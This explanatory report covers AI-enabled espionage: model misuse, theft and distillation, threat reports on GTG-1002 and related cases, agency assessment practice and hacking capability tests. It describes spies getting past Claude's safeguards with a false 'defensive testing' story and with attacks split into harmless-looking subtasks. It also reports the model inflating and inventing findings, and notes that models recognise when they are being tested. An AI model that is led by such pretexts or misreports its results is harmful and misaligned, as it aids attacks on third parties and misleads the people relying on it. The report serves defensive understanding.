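# How governments assess and warn of AI-enabled espionage, and what protection they ask of AI developers

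## AI and espionage: the three risks and why governments are involved

Espionage is the secret collection of information for a state, and counterintelligence is the work of finding and stopping it. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects both. Foreign intelligence services use AI models to spy, and they also want the models themselves and the knowledge used to build them. In October 2026 Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, told CNBC that companies and the government "need to be wary" of such spying, as Frudd (2026) reported in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*. He named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as states with significant technical capability of their own.

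A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and its developer is the company that trains it and controls access to it. Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's knowledge. The leading US developers therefore keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves and sell access to the models instead. Customers send a request (the prompt) and receive an answer, without getting the weights, either in a chat window or through an application programming interface (API), which connects their own software to the model. Other developers, several of them Chinese, release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download.

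Engineers can copy much of a model's ability from its answers alone, through a technique called distillation. They put many questions to one model, the "teacher", and train another, the "student", to answer the same way. This costs less than training the same abilities from scratch. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes the technique as well established and often legitimate. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model against its terms of use, which can take millions of API queries, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

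### Misuse, theft and copying

Public discussion often conflates three risks: misuse, in which a spy uses a model as a tool; theft, in which a spy steals the model or its developer's secrets; and copying, in which a rival reproduces the model's abilities through ordinary customer accounts. If a government asks developers for "better security" without specifying the risk, it may well get a measure that doesn't address the one it has in mind.

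The usual example of misuse is an operation that the developer Anthropic detected in September 2025 and labelled GTG-1002. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft that has not been peer reviewed, summarises how a group that Anthropic judged with high confidence to be Chinese and state-sponsored told the company's coding agent that it was doing defensive security testing. The group had the agent carry out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a campaign against roughly thirty organisations, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. On this account, the group used Anthropic's product but took nothing from the company, and the harm fell on third parties. Misuse does not have to involve hacking. Frudd cites Anthropic's findings that the Iranian regime used the company's models to track US Navy ships, and that a Chinese-linked operation used them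 in trying to recruit spies among Uyghurs in the Syrian army.

The developer can stop misuse by detecting and closing the accounts involved, and the target can stop it by keeping its own systems secure. The target's security matters more than one might expect, because the campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. The US National Security Agency took the same view on 3 September, when it warned that adversaries use AI to automate intrusions and published advice on basic cyber hygiene in response (NSA, 2026).

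Developers can contribute less to this defence as open-weight models improve, because they cannot cut off an intelligence service that runs such a model on its own computers. In July 2026 British and American government testers had Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attack a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to traverse. It completed the intrusion in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models, tested with their safeguards switched off, succeeded six or seven times in ten. In early December 2026 US officials suspected China-linked hackers of using ARTEX, an open-source AI tool, against several US agencies, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, though China denied it.

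The best-known example of theft is the case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that from May 2022 he spent about a year uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account, more than 1,000 of them by the 2025 indictment's count. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software Google uses to train large models. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which requires knowing or intending that a foreign government will benefit. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for insufficient evidence of that knowledge or intent, in a ruling quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The trade-secret convictions stood. Whether or not the theft was legally espionage, Google lost the same files and would have needed the same precautions.

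Ding's files also show that a thief might want more than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, covers the techniques and design know-how that make models better. A company can lock up weights because they are a digital object, but know-how is spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and an outsider can pick up some of it from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Protection against theft therefore has to cover staff and premises as well as servers.

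Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, describe an example of copying in their joint advisory of 8 September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of using resellers and shared pools of paid accounts to extract billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024. No weights left the developers' servers, so the agencies propose defences that focus on customers. They suggest that developers check identities more strictly and watch for single subscriptions with the traffic of a whole enterprise, as Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports. They also suggest giving suspects subtly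 altered answers.

Copying may not count as espionage. The agencies judge that it took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but that does not mean the government directed it, and a company that distils a competitor's model to improve its own product is not obviously collecting for a state. The US government has a separate reason to care. According to the NSA's summary of the advisory, which appears in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, better Chinese models strengthen China's military and its capacity for cyber-attack. That argument holds even if no intelligence officer was involved in the copying, but it depends on a link between commercial models and military use that the NSA states but does not demonstrate in the summary.

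Each defence does almost nothing against the other risks. Securing the model weights would not have hindered the GTG-1002 operators, who did not need them. Customer checks would not have caught Ding, who was an employee. Closing suspicious accounts would not stop someone from hiding a recording device in a meeting room, as prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of doing in October 2026.

One of these risks can still lead to another. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article from 2025, describes a "take and transfer" scenario in which a Chinese company obtains a stolen American model and distils its abilities into smaller, cheaper ones. DeepSeek had already distilled a model of its own in this way. Theft and copying can also lead to misuse, because the original developer cannot see what a spy does with a stolen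 or copied model.

### What each side knows

A developer can see its accounts, its models' prompts and answers, and its own networks, and it knows what its unreleased models can do. An intelligence agency has information about what a foreign service wants, how it recruits and breaks in, and whom it has targeted before.

A developer and a government agency may each see only part of an espionage operation that uses AI. If an account asks a model to collate the reported positions of naval vessels, the developer can read every word and still not know whether the user is a journalist, a ship enthusiast or an intelligence officer. An agency may know that a particular intelligence service has orders to follow those ships, but not that it is using a commercial model to do so. GTG-1002's operators also hid their purpose from the developer by presenting their requests as security testing, work that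 many honest customers also do. With copying, a developer may not even see all the requests. The companies in the September advisory spread theirs over several providers so that no single one would see the whole campaign.

The gap also affects decisions about theft, because how much protection a developer needs depends on who is trying to get in. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that AI companies face capable state attackers but have only limited access to classified intelligence about them, and that only a fraction of attacks become public. Its agenda draws on the views of more than twenty leaders and experts in industry, government and research. Some of its authors disclose that they work for firms selling the kind of services it recommends. This is a reason for caution about the recommendations, but less of a reason to doubt the point about intelligence,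 which people without that interest also make.

The US government, for its part, has limited knowledge of the technology. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University observed in 2025 that the government had funded and helped develop earlier technologies of this importance, whereas private companies hold critical information about frontier AI. The Cipher Brief article warns that foreign hackers who break into a developer could end up knowing more about its unreleased models than American officials do. An executive order of 2 June 2026 partly addresses this by setting up a voluntary arrangement for the government to see models early if they pass a classified threshold. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group close to the administration's aims, objects that the best models are undisclosed, available only to company staff, and not covered by the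 arrangement.

Most proposals for closing the gap focus on channels for sharing threat information. *After Mythos*, a playbook from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would have the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gather classified threat intelligence and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation gather reports from industry. The two would then be combined. War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, finds that several institutes are converging on similar proposals.

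Information sharing has limits. CSET concedes that agencies cannot pass on some intelligence without exposing its source, although they can still share what they know about running secure facilities. Companies worry about legal liability and about giving information to competitors. Better information also does not always enable effective action. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that Washington's plans would trouble Chinese laboratories.

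Governments and developers each know things the other doesn't, which is a good reason for them to exchange information. It is a weaker reason for governments to give orders, since a well-informed company might protect itself without being told to. To justify orders, one must also assume that companies left to themselves will spend too little on security. Governments also have reason to help directly, because some of the work is beyond any company. Gekker and colleagues list counterintelligence support against state infiltration among the things that only a government can provide at scale.

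### The main bodies

In the United States, five bodies do most of the work:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive computer systems.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure defend their networks.
- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates spying and the theft of trade secrets inside the country.
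- The Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies and coordinates their joint assessments; since October 2026 Clayton has also led the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's group on advanced AI.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, tests frontier models and works with their developers on standards.

The British and European bodies divide the ground differently:

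- The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, advises the public and companies on cyber defence.
- MI5, the UK's domestic security service, counters foreign spying on British soil.
- The UK's AI Security Institute tests what frontier models can do, and carried out the Kimi K3 assessment jointly with CAISI.
- The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act; it has no intelligence service behind it, since national security remains with the member states.

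Work on AI and espionage passes through these bodies in a rough order, starting with evidence from intelligence collection, criminal investigations and developers' own findings. Analysts turn this evidence into an assessment, a reasoned judgement with a stated probability, such as "likely" in the September advisory. If the agency can disclose enough of the assessment to be useful, it warns either selected companies or everyone. The warning usually recommends protective measures, and the law determines whether a developer may decline them.

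In June 2026, the US government introduced both a voluntary and a compulsory measure within a fortnight. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that the early look under the executive order is voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before letting any foreign person use its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

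## What is known about spies' use of AI models

Most of the public evidence on AI-enabled espionage, meaning spying in which an AI system does a substantial part of the work, comes from threat reports. These are reports in which AI developers describe misuse they found on their own services. The developers choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can rarely check the details. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written at length about spying. It gives each group it investigates a code beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group".

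### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known case is GTG-1002, a campaign that a suspected Chinese state group ran through Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. After detecting the activity, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts and notifying victims and authorities. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the roughly thirty targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. The few confirmed intrusions included some at technology companies and government agencies.

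The operators had built a framework around Claude Code in which the model split an attack into small jobs and handed them to other instances of itself. Each job looked like routine technical work on its own. The instances mostly ran the kind of open-source programs that security testers use. Anthropic found little custom malware and concluded that the operators had put their effort into connecting existing tools.

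Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases:

1. Human operators chose a target and gave the model their cover story of defensive testing.
2. The model mapped the target's systems, often working on several targets at once.
3. It looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. A human read the findings and approved the attack before it went ahead.
4. Once inside, the model collected passwords and other credentials, tested where each one worked and moved from system to system. Humans authorised the use of the credentials and any access to especially sensitive systems.
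5. The model searched databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value. A human approved the final choice of what to steal.
6. The model wrote up the work, as it had done throughout, so that operators could resume after a break. Anthropic saw signs that they later passed lasting access to other teams.

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the operation's tempo, number of requests and pattern of activity. At its peak the framework sent several requests a second, faster than a person could type them. Anthropic also gives timings for two episodes. In one, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human spent two to ten minutes. In the other, the model spent two to six hours extracting a database, while the human spent five to twenty minutes. On these figures, humans accounted for at most about a seventh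 of the working time, which is consistent with the estimate.

The percentage measures working time, however, not the importance of the work. The humans' share included the decisions to attack and to steal. Designing the framework also took human work, probably a good deal of it, but the percentage excludes this work because it does not count as "tactical".

The model also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. For example, it reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check every reported success. Anthropic considered this still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but did not say how many of the failed intrusions were due to these errors.

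### The dispute over Anthropic's account

Some security professionals criticised Anthropic's report. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who complained that Anthropic had given defenders no indicators of compromise, and who rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". These indicators are traces of an attack, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Without them, companies could not check whether the same group had attacked them, and researchers could not easily match the campaign to a known group.

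This complaint is fair, although indicators would have helped less than usual here. The group relied on common tools, so file fingerprints would have matched the work of many legitimate testers, though network addresses would still have been useful. Anthropic shared information privately with authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, but that does not help anyone else judge the published claims.

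Other critics disputed how much of the work was automated. Experts cited in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought that Anthropic had played down the human part, and some suspected a marketing exercise to make AI look more capable than it is. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, since it ends its report by arguing that the abilities the attackers used also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". But it also reported the invented results and the low number of successful intrusions, which a company that only wanted to advertise would probably have left out. It seems reasonable to accept that the group automated most of the hands-on work, and to treat the exact percentage as an estimate that nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce.

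Later evidence supports the general picture. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September 2026, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and includes indicators of compromise for a number of them. It reports that the operating model seen in GTG-1002 has spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, helped by public software that reproduces much of the same framework. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) provides some outside support. It describes a suspected Chinese group that used two such agent frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The software kept a running record of the target's exposed systems and chose its next tool by itself. Google's case makes a campaign like GTG-1002 more believable, but it does not confirm the figure of 80 to 90 per cent.

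Anthropic's tone has also become more careful. It now stresses that humans still make the decisions that matter most to them, such as whom to target, and that more autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm. In several of the most serious break-ins in the September report, a human directed every step of the operation.

### Hacking operations in the September 2026 report

Anthropic selected the September cases because they were notable or novel, so they do not show how common espionage is among its users. They also involve its less powerful models. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class.

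The largest spying operation by number of targets is GTG-10007, which went after roughly fifty organisations in education, energy, finance, health care and other sectors, as well as government agencies in several regions. Anthropic traced it to Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic describes three successful intrusions, in which the group took student data from an education-technology company, entered a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

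Much of the operation ran while its owners were away. One set of agents searched security products and network equipment for unknown flaws, and a single workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Thirteen other agents ran on a schedule and collected public material, including US military and government web pages. Another program summarised and scored this material in the style of an intelligence report and sent the digests to a portal.

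Anthropic calls GTG-10007 a sustained espionage operation, and the material the operators collected matches the priorities of the Chinese state. But Anthropic does not name an agency that commissioned the work. It also notes that the operators aimed their hands-on intrusions only at victims inside China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence effort. Contractors, or students building skills and exploits to sell, might behave in much the same way, so the case is weaker evidence of espionage than its size suggests.

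The link to a state is stronger for GTG-20006, a Russian operation. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting that ties the operators to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. They targeted more than twenty organisations, including ministries, embassies, defence and intelligence bodies and think tanks, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. They also stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart, which revealed its suppliers and an unannounced product. They took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

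This case stands out for how the group maintained its malware. Defenders usually respond to new malware by updating security products to recognise it, and the attackers then have to spend time and money on a replacement. GTG-20006 had AI agents monitor whether a product recognised one of its programs, then alter and rebuild the program until the product no longer did. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back to defenders, and that a capable attacker can outrun them "at least in theory". A human still made each targeting decision and refined the automated workflows when needed.

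Microsoft has corroborated part of the Russian case. To reach particular hotel guests, such as Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers, the group had broken into at least three firms that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. Microsoft's threat-intelligence team had published a report on this method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. According to Anthropic, the report covers the theft and the delivery of the malware, so it is better evidence of what happened to the guests than of how much of the work Claude did.

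### Profiling and recruiting people

Spying on people has traditionally required staff who know the language and have time to read. An intelligence service that wants a human source must find someone with access, work out what might persuade that person, make contact and keep the conversation going. In the case Anthropic labels GTG-14010, one operator used Claude in each of these steps.

The operator wanted information on Uyghur armed units that had recently joined the Syrian army and that the Chinese government regards as terrorist. The operator first used other software to extract messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude then turned the messages into structured records in Chinese and profiled people who might be open to an approach because of money trouble, separation from their families or disillusionment. The operator paid special attention to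 people with relatives still in Xinjiang. As Anthropic points out, only someone working with China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage.

The approach took several days. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted the messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. It also played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked whether the deception would convince the target. The operator offered money for reports on the units. Claude then put the results into a format that Anthropic suspects was meant for a case officer, who runs sources for an intelligence service. Claude declined some requests, including help with covert interrogation and with creating large numbers of fake personas.

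The case is good evidence that an operator can run a recruitment attempt in a language they do not speak. It does not show that such attempts work, because Anthropic does not report that anyone agreed to spy. Anthropic has low confidence in its view that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than an employee.

Another Chinese operation, GTG-14020, compiled dossiers on religious figures, including private citizens as well as prominent people. Its subjects included senior Catholic cardinals in Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist organisations and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Each dossier followed a template with sections for scandals and exploitable leverage. The operator also collected floor plans of religious buildings. Anthropic connects the work to the Chinese state partly because the targets match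 the priorities of the state's religious-affairs bodies, and partly because one user said they were an information security officer for the state.

Anthropic says that this unit once had many teams of analysts, and that a single office with an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month. Its case study describes the present workflow in detail but gives no figures for the earlier staffing, so it is uncertain how much labour the AI saves. There is better evidence that Chinese offices have made such work routine. In a related case, a local state security bureau wrote a manual on using AI for its daily briefings on dissidents abroad. The same bureau asked for the assembly point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

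GTG-30005, the Iran-linked work on US Navy ships, relied on publicly available sources. The operator had Claude help build software that compiled handbooks for targeting American naval forces in the region. It drew on ship and aircraft transponder identifiers, commercial satellite imagery, websites that reveal naval movements and the captions of public military photographs, from which it assembled a list of US personnel. The operator also asked for published weaknesses in the kinds of communications and control equipment that ships carry. A collection that links people, ships, positions and equipment is much more useful to an attacker than the same facts scattered over many sites. Anthropic passed what it knew to government authorities.

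In a similar case, GTG-17003, a self-described defence-intelligence writer in China used Claude to study American directed-energy weapons, which damage their targets with microwaves or other radiation. Over dozens of sessions, the user tried to identify one microwave-generating component and its supplier, to copy the weapon and find defences against it. The resulting briefings were for restricted circulation among senior party, military or security officials.

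Governments have not confirmed these accounts, and the accused states have said little about them. China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the September report and that it opposed smears against the country, according to The Straits Times' *How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations*. The Russian embassy in Washington did not respond to questions.

### What other companies have found

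Google's report of 11 May 2026 draws on a wider range of evidence than Anthropic's. It uses evidence of misuse of Google's own model, Gemini, and findings from Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins for clients. Google can therefore sometimes see an attack from the victim's side, whichever model the attacker used.

Google Threat Intelligence Group finds that attackers mostly use AI models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. State-linked groups from China and North Korea showed particular interest in finding software flaws. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test the code that exploits them. Google thinks this volume of work would be impractical without AI. APT27, a Chinese group, used Gemini to speed up work on software that probably manages a network for hiding the origin of attacks. In malware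 aimed at Ukrainian organisations, Google found large amounts of harmless filler code that a model had written to disguise the harmful part, including 32 checks of the computer's daylight-saving setting in one program.

Google also described attackers using AI models to profile individuals. Some asked for the hierarchy of a company's finance, security or personnel department so that they could write more convincing messages to the right employee. One tried to find out the exact make and model of a prominent person's computer and asked for photographs of the person using it.

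The most widely noticed finding in Google's report concerns criminals who had a working exploit for a zero-day flaw, one unknown to the software's maker. Google believes AI helped to develop the exploit, the first such case it has identified. It has high confidence in this conclusion but infers it from the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. It does not think the criminals used Gemini. The flaw let an attacker bypass the second step of a login, but only after entering a valid password. Google alerted the maker and may have prevented the planned mass attack.

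Anthropic's selected cases contain more autonomous operations than Google's report does. This may be partly because people buy Claude Code to carry out long technical tasks, and it may also be because Anthropic's cases run three months later. The two companies report similar findings on the related field of influence operations, in which states covertly try to sway opinion. Google found no "breakthrough capabilities" there, and Anthropic found that most of the content it discovered drew little or no genuine engagement.

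One case in the September report began with a tip from OpenAI about a returning offender on OpenAI's platform. Anthropic then found a campaign that used Claude for fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. Anthropic saw no government involvement, so the case is not espionage, but it shows that one operator may use models from several developers.

### What AI made cheaper and what it made possible

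Anthropic calls the difference AI makes to an attacker "uplift", and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The approach is sensible, but its findings are judgements, because nobody has run the same espionage campaign with and without a model, and the published cases rarely include a measured baseline.

The evidence mostly suggests that AI reduces the effort hacking takes. None of the intrusions in the September report depended on an entirely new technique. In Anthropic's view, each campaign needed less skilled labour, while the value of what an attacker could steal stayed about the same. If that is right, attacks should become more common on targets that used to be too unimportant to justify the effort.

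AI gives small groups and poorer states new abilities, while it mainly helps the largest intelligence services do more with the same staff. A large service already employs Arabic speakers and could have approached the same people in Syria without Claude, but a lone contractor with no Arabic probably could not have. The students in Changsha probably also needed AI to run research, intrusion and collection side by side, which would normally take several teams.

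Some technical developments may do more than save labor. Google argues that models are good at finding a kind of flaw that automated scanners tend to miss, in which the code runs correctly but rests on a mistaken assumption about whom to trust. A skilled human reviewer could also find such flaws, but not in thousands of programs. Google also examined PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini and receives instructions on where to tap. Earlier phone malware relied much more on a human operator for this. Google does not attribute PROMPTSPY to a state, so for now it shows only that spies could use such malware.

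If AI reduces the work of compiling a dossier enough, it can also change who gets watched. When a dossier takes an analyst a week, a service will reserve dossiers for people who matter to it. The Chinese religious-affairs operation covered private citizens as well as cardinals, and an Iran-linked group used Claude to profile hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. Analysts could have compiled any one of these dossiers without AI, but a service that can produce them in bulk has much less reason to leave ordinary members of a congregation or diaspora group alone.

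The need to check a model's output limits these savings. GTG-1002's operators had to verify what the model produced, and an intelligence service that acts on an invented dossier could waste effort or expose a source. There is little public evidence on how often this happens, because developers can see the model's answer but not how the spy's superiors responded to it.

### Limits of the evidence

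Nearly all of these cases come from companies' reports about the use of their own services. The suspected use of the open-source tool ARTEX against US agencies is one of the few first reported by someone other than a developer. Intelligence agencies may have much more information, but they have published little of it.

Anthropic said in its GTG-1002 report that it could see only what the group did with Claude. Without data from other companies, it assumed that attackers were using other frontier models in similar ways. Some groups deliberately spread their activity across several companies' models. Google found a Chinese group, UNC5673, using software that pools accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Others work through resellers or stolen access keys, so that their requests appear to come from a legitimate customer.

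The published cases probably also over-represent careless spies. Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic with foreign phone numbers and rerouted connections, then repeatedly named their institutions in conversation with the model. The Chinese religious-affairs user mentioned having an official job without being asked. A disciplined officer who asks short, dull questions from a clean account would leave much less evidence. The absence of known espionage on Anthropic's strongest models may therefore mean that its safeguards work, or that the people who got past them were better at hiding.

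Least is known about the models that spies run on their own computers. In one of the September cases, a consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system for the country's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system writes its dossiers with models installed on the service's own premises. Anthropic stopped the design work by closing the consultant's account, but the system continued to run. A Chinese researcher used Claude to build software for attacking air defences, with targets in Taiwan, and had also connected it to a privately hosted model. Anthropic learned of both systems only because their builders also used Claude. An intelligence service that used only open-weight models on its own computers would not appear in any developer's threat report.

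## How agencies turn evidence into an assessment

A threat report covers what one AI developer noticed on its own platform. An intelligence agency has to answer broader questions, such as how likely a foreign intelligence service is to use AI against British power companies in the next two years, and how much harm that would do. The officials who read the answer seldom see the evidence behind it, so they depend on the analysts to say how sure they are and why.

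### From evidence to judgement

Analysts work from four main kinds of evidence. Secret intelligence, such as an intercepted message or a report from a human source, is often the only direct evidence of what a foreign service wants. Incident data from past break-ins show what attackers have done, but only in cases the victims noticed. Threat reports show how some attackers used AI models. Capability tests, in which a laboratory has a model attempt an attack under controlled conditions, show what the model can do but not whether any spy is using it that way.

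Analysts use this evidence to judge whether the adversary wants to act (intent), whether it is able to (capability), whether it can reach the target (opportunity), and how bad the result would be (consequences). An adversary is an immediate threat only if intent, capability and opportunity are all present. A service that is eager to read a ministry's mail but cannot break its encryption is not an immediate threat, though it may become one. Analysts with excellent evidence of intent can still misjudge the threat if they have guessed at capability.

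A recent example concerns encryption, which keeps data unreadable to anyone without the key. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director published a joint statement on it. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies assessed these discoveries together with the companies. There was already evidence of intent. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA said that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. The stolen data also give them the opportunity. They seem to lack the capability, but in the joint statement the agencies expect them to acquire it at some point. The consequences would be severe, because nearly all modern communications rely on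 cryptography.

The three agencies concluded in a joint statement that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA referred to a "significant threat" in its own release. Both can be true, because the NSA was also counting future quantum computers, while the joint statement dealt with what AI had achieved so far. Neither phrase has a probability attached, and the agencies did not name the affected systems, so a reader's level of alarm could depend on which document they saw.

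### Probability and confidence

Analysts have long known that words alone can mislead. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent.

American and British agencies now tie such words to ranges of percentages. The American scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for written analysis. The British one is the "probability yardstick" issued by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment.

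| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

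The gaps in the British scale are deliberate, so that analysts don't have to argue over a percentage point at a boundary. The British and American scales mostly agree but differ in the middle. An event with a 40 per cent chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, so a minister comparing assessments from the two countries might think the allies disagree.

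The ranges also show how much doubt a word leaves. In September 2026 three US agencies judged that Chinese companies had copied American models "likely with Chinese government awareness". On the American scale, "likely" leaves a 20 to 45 per cent chance that the government did not know.

Confidence, as distinct from probability, describes how good the evidence is and how much the judgement depends on assumptions. Agencies usually grade it as high, moderate or low. Someone can say with high confidence that an ordinary coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. They might also say 50 per cent when asked about an election between two unknown candidates in an unfamiliar country, but with low confidence, because a single opinion poll could change the estimate a lot. The directive tells analysts not to put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, since readers tend to confuse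 the two.

A "low confidence" judgment is one based on little evidence, though it is often misread as one that is probably false. Anthropic had low confidence in its view that the operator who approached Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor rather than a state employee. A reader should expect that view to change if more evidence turns up, but should not conclude from the low confidence that the operator was probably a state employee.

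### Two published assessments

In May 2025, the UK's NCSC published an assessment of AI and cyber threats up to 2027. The assessment drew on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources, and used the British probability scale throughout. The NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly continue to make parts of a cyber intrusion more effective and efficient. It saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, assuming defences lagged or stayed the same. It thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 because they would still need skilled people.

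The most probable of these judgements is the least informative, because AI could hardly fail to make some part of an intrusion more efficient. The judgement about vulnerable systems is more useful because it includes a condition, so defenders can see what they could do to keep it from coming true.

Four months after the NCSC made its judgement about automation, Anthropic detected GTG-1002. The judgement was strictly correct, since humans still approved the main steps of that campaign. But a company that took "unlikely before 2027" to mean it had two quiet years would have been badly prepared, because defenders have reason to care when AI takes over the first 80 or 90 per cent of the work, and the forecast covered only the last few per cent.

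The main American product is the Annual Threat Assessment, in which the Director of National Intelligence covers threats of all kinds. The 2025 edition judged that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. "Almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95 per cent that the strategy exists; the judgement does not estimate how likely it is to succeed.

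### Capability tests

Until recently, most tests of a model's hacking ability were separate puzzles, such as finding one flaw in one program. A real intrusion requires many steps in the right order, and a mistake in an early step can ruin the later ones. The UK's AI Security Institute therefore built the simulated corporate network that Kimi K3 later attacked. A model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it.

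In April 2026 Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By July the strongest closed models, without their safeguards, succeeded in six or seven of ten, while Kimi K3 succeeded in one. The trend is clearer than the individual scores, because ten attempts is a small sample. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so a difference of one or two successes is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

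The simulation leaves out several things that would make a real attack harder, including a defender on the network and a penalty for setting off alarms. These omissions greatly affect what a low score means. If a model succeeds in one attempt in ten, and an attacker can try ten times without anyone noticing, the chance of at least one success is about 65 per cent. An alert defender might stop the attacker after the first failed attempt.

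Other omissions can make tests understate the risk. An intelligence service can spend months building software around a model, as the GTG-1002 operators did, while a laboratory usually spends much less time on this. IAPS lists this among the weaknesses of current tests in its playbook on frontier AI. It adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that existing methods cannot properly measure how well a developer's safeguards work. The last weakness is a problem for analysts because a spy who uses a closed model has to get past the safeguards that the laboratory switched off for its tests.

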